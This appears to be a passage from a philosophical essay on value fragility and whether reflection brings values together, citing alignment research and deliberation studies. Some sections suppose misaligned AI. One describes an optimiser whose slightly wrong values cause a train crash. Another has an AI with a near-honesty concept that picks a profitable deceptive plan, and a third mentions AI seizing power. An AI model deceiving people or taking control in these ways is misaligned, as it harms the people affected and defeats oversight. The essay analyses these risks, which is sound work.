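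A third assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes. An honest person might refuse to tell one lie even if it would prevent five other people from lying. Reflection could make her uneasy about this, because if lies are bad, it seems odd not to want fewer of them. But she could reply that she only wanted to avoid being a liar, not to minimise the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith notes that values like hers are often hard to fit into a consistent utility function. One way is to treat "five lies by others" and "one lie by me" as different kinds of outcome. Gustafsson warns that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, no series of choices will count as irrational, so he allows it only where a rational person could care about the difference. But she and the utilitarian already disagree about whether she could rationally care who tells the lie.

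Finally, the paperclip maximiser values only one thing, which none of the four axioms requires. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that even an agent that maximises its goals may have a rich and broad set of them. In his example, self-preservation might help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respect for what humans want. So we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight it gives each. Systematisation is the main reason to expect reflection to reduce an agent's goals to one, and how far it goes depends on how much the agent cares about simplicity.

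Having many goals doesn't guarantee a varied future, though. Priya still cared about wilderness after she adopted her weights, but she left none on her island because a square kilometre of town always scored higher.

### Satisficing and mild optimisation

A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough. An agent with bounded utility may still look for the best option, even though its utility has an upper limit. The two can behave very differently.

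Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if there is at least one working paperclip and 0 if there isn't. Each paperclip has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. Making one paperclip gives the AI an expected utility of 0.99, making two gives it 0.9999 and making three gives it 0.999999. If it maximises expected utility and cares about nothing else, it will keep making paperclips, even though each adds less than the last. But these gains are so small that even a slight concern for something else would make it stop. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 could stop after the first.

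A satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome above a set threshold, might still choose an extreme plan. If its goal is to make enough paperclips, making a million would meet the threshold, and so would building another AI to make as many as possible. Researchers on mild optimisation look for ways to keep a powerful agent from optimising so hard. For example, an agent could choose at random from the better plans that people would ordinarily consider, and ignore strange plans even when they score higher.

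Carlsmith raises the objection that "less optimised" seems to be just another word for "worse". If Omar ranks every possible future and picks the tenth best, he has chosen something worse, by his own standards, than he could have had. If he can change himself, he also has a reason, on reflection, to stop being so mild.

Carlsmith makes an exception for moral uncertainty. Suppose Ruth isn't sure what she would value on reflection and scores possible futures by her best guess. The future with the highest score may be one she has badly overrated, especially if it is unlike anything she has experienced. She might do better to choose a more familiar future with a slightly lower score. This is consistent with the objection, because the familiar future is the better choice by her own standards once she allows for her mistakes. But it means an agent trying to do as well as possible may have a reason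 not to optimise very hard for its current guess. That reason would weaken as Ruth became surer of her values.

The objection also assumes the agent has a complete ranking. When Priya had gaps in her preferences, the cottages weren't worse than the town by her standards, so she had no reason to regret building them. Someone may also value restraint for its own sake. If Omar wants to leave most of the universe for other people to shape, a future he has optimised in every detail is not his best future, however much exhilaration it contains.

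## How similar two sets of values must be to favour similar futures

Suppose Omar doesn't want to leave any of the universe to other people, and optimises all of it for his own values as hard as he can. How close would his values have to be to Ruth's for her to be happy with the result? If near agreement is enough, reflection only has to bring their values roughly together, but if values are fragile, even a small remaining difference could make the result nearly worthless to her.

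### The argument for fragility

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. Besides his example of a future without boredom, he imagined a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagined a mind that places no value on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (He wasn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

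Yudkowsky could accept a future of strange beings pursuing pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thought it would come about only if someone wanted it. A mind that doesn't value novelty has no reason to devote resources to it, unless trying new things helps it get something else. He expected most possible maximisers to explore for as long as it was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found.

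Yudkowsky claimed that several omissions would each be ruinous, but not that every omission would be. How much value an omission removes depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of novelty, consciousness and contact with reality. If its value is the sum of these scores, a future without novelty can still have two thirds of the greatest possible value. If its value is the product, a future without novelty is worth nothing, whatever its other scores. Yudkowsky's examples are most persuasive to people who think the parts multiply.

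A more general argument uses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Carlsmith thinks the relevant version is "extremal Goodhart", which concerns very wide searches. In a primary school, height is a fairly good guide to age, so a teacher looking for one of the oldest pupils could start with the tallest. But the tallest person in the whole country could be almost any adult age. Similarly, Ruth and Omar may agree closely about the options people ordinarily face but disagree about many of the options open to a superintelligence. If the agreement breaks down completely, the future Omar likes best will be no better by Ruth's values, on average, than a random arrangement of matter.

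Carlsmith extends the worry to differences between humans, and points out that the same reasoning also seems to apply to one person at different ages. If Ruth finds it hard to believe that her younger self's ideal future would be worthless to her, she has a reason to doubt the argument. If she does believe it, she should worry about other people as well as AI. The argument could instead rely on AI systems differing from humans much more than humans differ from one another, but then it would no longer be about slight differences.

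### When near agreement is enough

Some small differences are provably harmless. Let *R*(*x*) be Ruth's score for a future *x* and *O*(*x*) be Omar's, and suppose their scores never differ by more than *ε* for any available future. Call Ruth's favourite future *r* and Omar's favourite *o*. Then:

- *R*(*o*) ≥ *O*(*o*) − *ε*, because their scores for *o* differ by at most *ε*.
- *O*(*o*) ≥ *O*(*r*), because *o* is Omar's favourite.
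- *O*(*r*) ≥ *R*(*r*) − *ε*, because their scores for *r* differ by at most *ε*.

Together these give *R*(*o*) ≥ *R*(*r*) − 2*ε*. If Ruth and Omar score futures out of 100 and their scores for the same future never differ by more than 1 point, Ruth will score Omar's favourite future at most 2 points below her own favourite, however thoroughly he searches.

The proof relies only on their agreement about *r* and *o*, so Ruth would lose no more than 2*ε* even if they disagreed wildly about every other future. Reflection would therefore bring them close enough if it made them roughly agree about how good their two favourites are. But if those favourites are unlike anything they have experienced, we can't infer from agreement about toothaches and charities whether they meet this condition.

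Ruth may also do well if they sometimes disagree by a lot. Suppose their scores for possible futures follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. Each person's scores then form a bell curve, and a future that is one standard deviation above average for Omar is, on average, 0.9 standard deviations above average for Ruth. If Omar picks the best of a million independent options, it will score about 4.86 standard deviations above average for him. For Ruth it will score about

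0.9 × 4.86 ≈ 4.38.

Omar's choice scores about 4.38 for Ruth. If she had chosen, she would have got about 4.86, so she loses only a tenth of her possible gain over an average future. Only about six of the million options would score higher for her than Omar's choice. Searching more options would help her, since Omar's best option out of a billion would score about 6.1 for him and 5.5 for her.

So imperfect correlation makes values fragile only if the correlation weakens among the options Omar picks when he searches harder. Suppose he adds a billion unfamiliar futures to the original million. Each person's scores for these follow the same bell curve as before, but the two sets of scores are unrelated. The best option for Omar will be an unfamiliar one 999 times out of 1,000. It will score about 6.1 for him and, on average, about 0 for Ruth. Even if a correlation of 0.5 remained among the unfamiliar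 futures, she would get only about 3.0, less than she got when he had fewer options.

These sums treat Ruth's score as the amount of value she sees in a future. If each extra standard deviation instead made a future ten times as valuable to her, a future at 4.38 would be worth only about a third as much as one at 4.86. Values that rise this steeply could be fragile even with a strong correlation.

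### Grace's doubts

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps she sees in the basic argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk. She had earlier questioned whether small errors in an AI's values would usually be ruinous. Yudkowsky's imaginary minds each lack a whole component of human values, like a description of a face that leaves out the nostrils. Grace thinks machine learning produces different errors. Programs that learn from photographs can produce faces that look right in nearly every respect, and an AI that learned human values from examples might get them slightly wrong in similarly harmless ways.

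Critics replied that seeking the best possible future is more like searching for the most face-like image possible than like producing a typical face. Researchers who search for the image that most strongly activates part of a recognition network often get noise and meaningless patterns. Grace's defenders answered that image generators produce faces without maximising how face-like they are, and that an AI might make plans in a similar way. But such an AI might struggle to produce plans much better than the ones it learned from.

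Carlsmith finds it unclear how to test what an AI's concepts are like at the extreme. Current systems draw quite reasonable cats when asked for the most cat-like image possible. A mathematical search for the input that a network rates most highly as a cat might find something else. But a similar search of a human mind might also find something strange, since people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

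Grace's comparison is less reassuring about Ruth and Omar, because Omar disagrees with Ruth about which experience is best and would maximise the one he favours. He hasn't learned a faulty version of her values or forgotten happiness, consciousness or anything else she cares about.

Her other doubt is about speed, because a slightly wrong set of values is most dangerous if an AI takes over suddenly and keeps those values for good. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could correct them, much as laws and social pressure now restrain people and companies with bad aims. The result would depend on whether the corrections kept up with the systems' growing influence. Grace also thinks that even if somewhat wrong values became permanent, the future might still be wonderful, though not the best possible.

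### What a similarity test can guarantee

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who train an agent, make sure its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. The question is which tests would rule out a disaster.

An optimiser in this model starts with a probability for each state of the world and changes those probabilities to suit the agent's values. The number *k* represents its power, and at *k* = 0 it changes nothing. As *k* grows, the average score under the agent's values never falls, and probability concentrates on states that the agent scores close to its maximum. For example, an optimiser could multiply the probability of each state *x* by *e*^(*k* × *g*(*x*)), where *g*(*x*) is the agent's score for that state, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Cross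 and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if every optimiser, from every starting point that gives all states some chance, would push average human value towards its lowest possible level as *k* grows without limit.

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and both humans and the agent score each one from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states they score differently. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Humans want both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn. The table shows the scores from this example and the probabilities calculated for the optimiser just described, with equal chances at the start.

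| State | Human score | Agent's score | Probability at *k* = 0 | At *k* = 10 | At *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |
| Average human score | | | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.006 |

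The agent agrees with humans about three out of four states and still causes a crash. Cross and colleagues proved that some catastrophic set of values will pass any test that allows disagreement about even one state, provided that humans don't give every state the same score and don't give any state the maximum score of 1. A junction with 20 such switches has more than a million possible settings, and the researchers would have to be sure that the agent scored every one correctly.

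The test can be less strict if humans consider some states perfect. As long as humans use at least three different scores, a catastrophic agent has to disagree with them about every perfect state and at least one other. If 99 states out of 1,000 are perfect, any test that allows disagreement about less than 10 per cent of states will exclude catastrophic values. But this is partly because the definition of "catastrophic" is strict. An agent that gives a score of 1 to both a perfect state and a crash might choose either, but its values don't count as catastrophic because some optimisers with those values would choose the perfect state.

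Another version has a continuous range of states, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test ensures that the agent's score for a randomly chosen state will probably be within some tolerance of the human score. Cross and colleagues proved that some catastrophic value function will always pass, however small the tolerance or rare the exceptions. Roughly, their proof takes the human value function and adds a very narrow spike at the state humans like least, so that the agent gives this state the highest score. A powerful enough optimiser will find the spike even if it is so narrow that researchers sampling states at random will almost certainly miss it.

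This is consistent with the 2*ε* result, which requires the scores to be close everywhere. The test ensures only that they are close almost everywhere, and no amount of random sampling can rule out a small region where they differ sharply.

Cross and colleagues also considered agents that care about everything humans care about but make different trade-offs. They imagine an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. The agent won't choose a combination if it could improve one of these without reducing the other. But each of the remaining combinations is the favourite of some agent that values both. One such agent would serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice customer satisfaction completely. The worst possible result for humans is the remaining combination they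 like least.

Priya and Tom built different islands for the same reason, and weights further apart would have made Priya's island worth even less to Tom. But two agents with similar weights may choose completely different futures without either losing much from the other's choice. Suppose the restaurant's satisfaction score *s* and meals score *m* can't add up to more than 1. If humans value 1.1*s* + *m* and the agent values *s* + 1.1*m*, the agent will put everything into meals, but humans will still get 91 per cent of the value they could have had.

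These theorems prove that catastrophic values can pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the function with a spike isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to suit humans well. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible value function. They can't work this out just by assuming that simpler functions are more likely, because a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it. By choosing a suitable language, they could make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as they liked.

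For Ruth and Omar, what matters is how people's values actually differ. Omar's liking for exhilaration may matter a great deal because he would deliberately seek out a future that satisfies it, even though it is nothing like a spike at the future Ruth hates most.

### Exceptions

Some people would do well in a future that someone else had optimised. Carlsmith contrasts wanting at least one paperclip with wanting as many as possible. Someone who wants at least one would be satisfied with a paperclip maximiser's ideal universe, but the maximiser would be very disappointed with a universe with only one paperclip. So values can be fragile in one direction and not the other. But being easy to satisfy doesn't always help. If Alice wants only a single rose garden to survive, Omar could satisfy her with almost none of his resources, but he would still dig up the garden if he used every atom to produce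 exhilaration.

People who mainly want to avoid bad things also have less to fear. Carlsmith points out that someone focused on preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe full of paperclips, staples or rocks. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and even belong to the same blogging communities, but classical utilitarians would seek a universe of bliss and negative utilitarians an empty one.

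Although their ideal futures are opposites, they don't have the same amount to lose. Suppose Ruth creates a billion units of happiness and no suffering. A negative utilitarian would find this just as good as an empty universe, while Ruth would think an empty universe had wasted a billion units of happiness. If Ruth's future also contained a thousand units of suffering, she would think it only slightly worse, but the negative utilitarian would now prefer the empty universe.

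Omar might also care how things go by Ruth's values. Suppose he gives her a share *r* of all resources and uses the rest for exhilaration, and that he gives a weight of 0.01 to her satisfaction and 0.99 to his own. If Ruth could get everything she wanted from a thousandth of all resources, he would maximise

0.99 × (1 − *r*) + 0.01 × min(1, 1,000*r*).

Giving her the first thousandth of the universe adds 0.01 to his total and subtracts only 0.00099, so he gives it to her. She is completely satisfied, and he keeps the other 99.9 per cent.

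But Ruth is a classical utilitarian and wants as much contentment as possible. If her satisfaction is *r*, each unit of resources he gives her loses him 99 times as much value as it adds, so he gives her nothing. He has no reason to share unless he gives her values at least as much weight as his own. A little concern therefore helps people a lot if their values are easy to satisfy, but may not help people who always want more.

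Carlsmith adds that Omar would have to know how to help Ruth and do so without mixing in his own preferences. This may be hard in a future unlike anything either of them has seen. He might sincerely try to satisfy her values and build something he considers contentment but she considers mild exhilaration. He might also stop caring about her values after thinking about it long enough.

### Sharing goals and respecting limits

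In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange, inhuman drives, and that powerful systems with such drives would be disastrous. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the book puts little weight on his old argument about fragility. Yudkowsky now thinks that current methods are too crude to produce an AI that shares all but one or two human values.

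In his reply to the book, Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimised the world extremely hard for long-term goals that weren't exactly right, the result would be roughly worthless to humans, unless the AI also gave real weight to something that was exactly right. But he doesn't think a safe AI needs long-term goals that humans would be happy to see optimised this hard. It could instead follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as seizing power, because of what those actions are.

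Slight differences may matter less for this purpose. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in certain other cases. The AI will act dishonestly only if it meets one of those cases. Human ideas of honesty differ too, but two people who disagree about far-fetched examples may both still tell the truth in an unusual situation that actually arises. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in photographs, which a program can do reliably even if its concept of a cat is rather odd. The program would probably need a more accurate concept to create the most cat-like image possible.

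The comparison works less well if the AI has a reason to look for cases where the two concepts differ. Suppose honesty and schmonesty give the same verdict on 999 plans in every 1,000, and the AI rejects any plan that isn't schmonest. If it chose among the rest at random, it would be dishonest at most about one time in a thousand. But suppose someone tells it to make as much money as possible, and it compares 10,000 plans. Up to ten of them might be schmonest but dishonest, and if deceiving people is profitable, the plan it picks may well be one of those.

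Carlsmith concedes that small errors are a problem when a limit has to restrain an agent pursuing some other goal. He is less worried about an AI that pursues goals only as a way of following instructions, because a slightly wrong idea of following instructions may also make it pursue those goals less effectively. He hasn't seen a good argument that slightly different limits usually lead to catastrophe. Even so, he thinks people should try very hard to avoid relying on superintelligent AIs with alien motives.

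Ruth could apply the same reasoning to Omar. If he would never take control of the future without other people's consent, she has less need for him to share her view of the best experience. They would still need to agree about what counts as consent in the situations that arise. The more he wants a universe of exhilaration, the more reason he has to look for situations where they disagree.

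## Reasons to expect reflection to bring values together

Ruth would have less to fear from Omar if, after enough thought, he came to want the same future as she does. Some philosophers expect reflection to bring nearly everyone's values together in this way. Some of them think it would rid people of false beliefs, lead them to the same moral truths or make them fully rational. Others base their expectation on the psychology that humans already share.

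### Mistakes about facts and reasoning

Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, to use Forethought's example, only because they expect different consequences. If one of them fears that families will put pressure on sick relatives, good evidence about whether this happens might settle the matter. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people recognise once someone points them out. Superintelligent advisers should be good at correcting both kinds of mistake, so if most disagreement comes from such mistakes, most of it should disappear.

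But mistakes can also hide a disagreement. Suppose Priya and Tom both oppose a new dam, Priya because she thinks it will flood a village and Tom because it will destroy a wetland. When Priya learns that the village is safe, she changes sides, so they now disagree because she knows more.

People may also agree now because there is still little they can do. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of desires can both support a hospital, although neither values health for its own sake. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they will have to decide what to use their health and wealth for. The person who values pleasure might aim for a state of uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the other would see little point in it.

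A defender can reply that values that look basic often depend on factual beliefs too. A man may not care what happens to fish because he believes they feel nothing, and he might start to care if he learned otherwise. The answers about abortion in Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's survey showed that not everyone expects to respond like that. But people may be wrong about how they would respond, and nobody knows how much moral disagreement would remain if everyone knew all the facts.

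### Moral truth

If moral realists are right, careful reasoners might come to agree about ethics for the same reason they agree about arithmetic. Derek Parfit hoped for such agreement, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences such as self-interest. He thought that if people still disagreed deeply under those conditions, it would be hard for anyone to be confident that they could recognise moral truths.

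Parfit's main evidence was that three rival theories seemed to agree once he had improved them. Followers of Kant ask which principles everyone could rationally choose. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit argued that the best versions of these theories lead to the same principles, so their supporters are working toward the same theory from different starting points.

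Even if he was right, Ruth and Omar could accept the combined theory and still disagree. To use it to judge which acts are wrong, they need to know what makes things go best, and they disagree about that.

Parfit also argued that desires can be irrational even when they are consistent and involve no factual mistake. He imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Monday. If Parfit is right that this preference is irrational, reflection can correct people's desires as well as their beliefs about facts, and it might lead everyone to reject either Ruth's ideal or Omar's. But a preference for exhilaration over contentment is much less obviously irrational.

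Forethought objects that even if everyone would find the moral truth, they might not act on it. If ethics doesn't depend on what people want, the correct view may strike most of them as strange or even alien. They might believe it without acting on it, or avoid learning it in case it changed their motives. Forethought still thinks people are more likely to agree, and to act on their agreement, if moral realism is true, but it expects realism to increase agreement in belief more than agreement in action.

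A realist can reply that fully rational people act on the reasons they recognise. On this view, someone who sees the moral truth and doesn't care about it is not yet fully rational.

### What fully rational agents want

Michael Smith's theory connects belief to motivation by defining reasons in terms of what people would desire if they were fully rational. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that talk of reasons makes sense only if all fully rational people would want the same things. When Ruth says there is reason to fill the future with contentment and Omar denies it, they seem to contradict each other. If each were only reporting what their own fully rational self would want, they could both be right.

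On Smith's account, such reasons exist only if rational desires converge. As grounds for expecting convergence, he pointed to the many moral arguments that have ended in agreement. Where disagreement has persisted, he thought the explanation was often that people had failed to reflect, for example because they deferred to a religious authority.

David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had given no good reason to expect convergence. Tastes are an obvious difficulty, since making a wine lover and a beer lover more rational needn't change what they like. Smith's answer was to count people's tastes among their circumstances. Rational people could then all agree that wine drinkers have a reason to go to the wine bar and beer drinkers don't. Ruth and Omar could likewise agree that anyone who prefers contentment should have it. But that wouldn't settle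 what to do with the rest of the universe, where nobody lives yet and whoever is in charge will have to decide which tastes the inhabitants have.

Smith also discussed a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich however much it harms other people. Smith considered the criminal arrogant for keeping this opinion when so many others who have thought about it disagree. But their disagreement gives him reason to be humble only if they are all answering the same question, which he might have got wrong. If rational desires can differ from person to person, other people's desires are no more evidence against his than one person's liking for beer is evidence against another's liking for wine.

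Smith later tried to derive some shared desires from what it takes to be an ideal agent. He argued that such an agent would want to help people have rational capacities and not to interfere with anyone's use of them. If he is right, a fully rational Omar would leave Ruth free to think and choose for herself, which would matter a lot to her. But they could still want different things for the rest of the universe.

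### A shared psychology

Someone who rejects moral truth can still expect humans to agree on reflection because they are so alike. As Carlsmith notes, they have similar bodies, genes and brains, and they absorb their culture in similar ways. Almost everyone dislikes pain and wants friends. If two people begin with nearly the same feelings and think in nearly the same way, they may reach the same conclusions.

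Carlsmith calls the claim that humans would reliably converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". One problem is that people with similar minds needn't want the same outcome. Two exact copies of a completely selfish man, for example, would each want the only palace for himself. Most people are partly selfish and care especially about their own families and communities. Some of the resulting conflict might survive reflection, unless reflection made people impartial or they became rich enough to satisfy their selfish desires.

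The similarity might not last either. Forethought expects advanced technology to let people change their own natures. Some may stay much as they are, while others enhance their bodies or become software and rewrite themselves. People may also choose AI advisers with different training and personalities. Ruth and Omar could then do most of their reflection with minds that had little in common.

They could reduce this risk by agreeing to think things through before changing themselves. Despite his objection, Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create futures far better than a universe of paperclips, even by other people's standards.

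### Past moral progress

Views about slavery, democracy, women and sex have changed greatly over the last few centuries, often in the same direction in different countries. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, in which industrialising societies tend to move from traditional to secular values, and later from a concern with survival to one with self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If people changed their views because they became wiser and better educated, further reflection might bring further agreement.

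Forethought finds this argument weak. People who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. The agreement may also have other causes. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Liberal societies may also do better in an industrial economy, in which case the trend might end once human labour has no economic value.

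Some moral views also imply that there has been less progress than most people think. Utilitarians like Ruth and Omar might regret that families have become smaller. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were killing over 70 billion land animals a year.

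A defender can reply that before Britain pressed other countries to give up slavery, campaigners had to turn Britain itself against the slave trade, and they relied heavily on testimony and argument. But progress has often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and designers might create digital minds that never complain. So the methods that brought agreement in the past may fail on the question that divides Ruth and Omar, which is mostly about beings who don't yet exist.

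### America in One Room

Researchers have measured how people's opinions change over a few days of discussion, though not over a thousand years of reflection. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens give their opinions on an issue, learn about it, discuss it and then give their opinions again.

One such poll, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). The voters read balanced briefing papers, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. Before and after the event, they privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions but didn't take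 part in the discussions.

The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, most Democrats with an opinion were on one side and most Republicans on the other, and at least 15 per cent of each party had chosen the most extreme rating. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The averages moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, which had divided the parties less.

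| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

The parties often drew closer without both moving toward the middle. For example, support for the savings bond fell in both parties, but it fell more among Democrats. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew slightly.

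Fishkin and colleagues say that in earlier polls, people who received information without discussing it changed their opinions little or not at all. This is some evidence against the argument from factual error, unless people need discussion to take the facts seriously.

Most of the movement in policy views didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 by July 2020. The long-term changes in policy views seemed to disappear when compared with the control group, although participants still voted differently from that group a year later.

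The participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources, and to a bitter election campaign. More deliberation might have had a more lasting effect. But the views people held at the end of the weekend were not necessarily the ones they would have settled on.

### Talking to like-minded people

In Dallas, people with different opinions talked to each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*) studied discussion among people who already agreed with each other. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups drawn from a single city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

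The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, but the two cities moved further apart. People's anonymous statements also became more extreme, so they weren't just trying to impress their neighbours.

Sunstein's explanation is that members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for their own side and adjust their views as they compare themselves with others in the group. Fishkin and colleagues tried to prevent both effects in Dallas by presenting arguments for each side and keeping people's final ratings confidential.

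So whether reflection brings people's values together may depend on whom they reflect with. Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI imagines humanity maturing together, which is more like the weekend in Dallas. If Ruth and Omar reflect separately, each with an AI adviser that shares their outlook, the result may be more like what happened in the Colorado groups.

### Disagreement among philosophers

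Philosophers spend whole careers on questions like these, often discussing them with people who disagree. The 2020 PhilPapers survey had 1,785 participants, all professional philosophers. In it, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, about 32 per cent favoured deontology, which focuses on duties, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could choose more than one. 48 per cent thought it was permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 45 per cent favoured vegetarianism or veganism.

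They agreed more on some other questions. Among those who gave a view on abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, 82 per cent thought it permissible in ordinary cases. Asked about an experience machine, which would give them pleasant experiences with no contact with reality, 77 per cent said they wouldn't enter it and 13 per cent said they would.

Philosophers who answered both surveys had changed little as a group. Most views gained or lost less than 2 percentage points in popularity relative to their rivals, though virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4.0. These are net figures, so changes of mind in opposite directions cancel out.

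These results suggest that a decade of professional reflection does little to remove disagreement. They are weaker evidence about what much longer or better reflection would do. Philosophers can also build their reputations by defending unusual positions, and a survey of philosophical disputes is likely to leave out questions that everyone considers settled.

### Deliberation with AI

AI could make deliberation easier and perhaps more effective. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a mediator built from language models. People in the UK, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted statements of the group's view, predicted how each member would rank them and used those predictions to choose the best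 ones. The members ranked these, criticised the winner and then ranked revised statements.

The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement didn't increase when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

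Tessler and colleagues also held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They found some evidence on five of the nine questions that people in different groups changed their views in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit, however, didn't change.

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a letter, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They suggested that participants may have trusted the AI mediator because they misunderstood how it worked and thought it more objective than it was. But AI may not have been essential to the result, since participants' views converged to a similar degree when they preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's.

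Other trials have found less convergence. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes two experiments, with 204 and 675 people, in which groups of three decided how to divide a charity budget. An AI facilitator did not significantly improve consensus, although participants preferred to have one. The main reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation didn't become more equal.

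In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models from 2025. About three quarters discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room, and the rest talked about travel. On average, those who discussed the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as people in the polls. The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the conversations with AI didn't narrow it.

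### Less disagreement and the same ideal future

Some of these measures are weak evidence of whether people's values have converged. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) notes that several chatbot studies count movement towards the middle of a scale as success. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by which side people were on, so slight agreement counted the same as strong agreement. They point out that people may endorse a group's statement because they think the process was fair, even if the statement doesn't fully match their own view.

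Average disagreement could fall even as the disagreement that matters most to Ruth grows. Suppose she and Omar rate 100 proposals from 0 to 10 and differ by 3 points on each. After a long discussion, they differ by only 0.9 points on 99 of them. But they now differ by the full 10 points on the last, a proposal to fill the universe with exhilaration, which would affect almost everything. Their average disagreement has still fallen from 3 points to about 1.

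People can also disagree about how good every possible future is and still want the same one. If Omar always scored each future 3 points higher than Ruth did, their average disagreement would stay at 3 points, but they would have the same favourite.

Deliberative polls mostly ask about policies such as visas, taxes and the minimum wage, and people with very different ideals may support the same policy for different reasons. To find out whether reflection brings those ideals together, researchers would also have to ask people, before and after they deliberate, to choose between whole futures, such as one full of contentment and one full of exhilaration.

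## Reasons to expect reflection to drive values apart

Ruth and Omar agree about toothaches, charities and promises, and they might also agree about most policies in a deliberative poll. Reflection could still drive their values apart, because thinking a value through means applying it to cases that nobody has had to judge.

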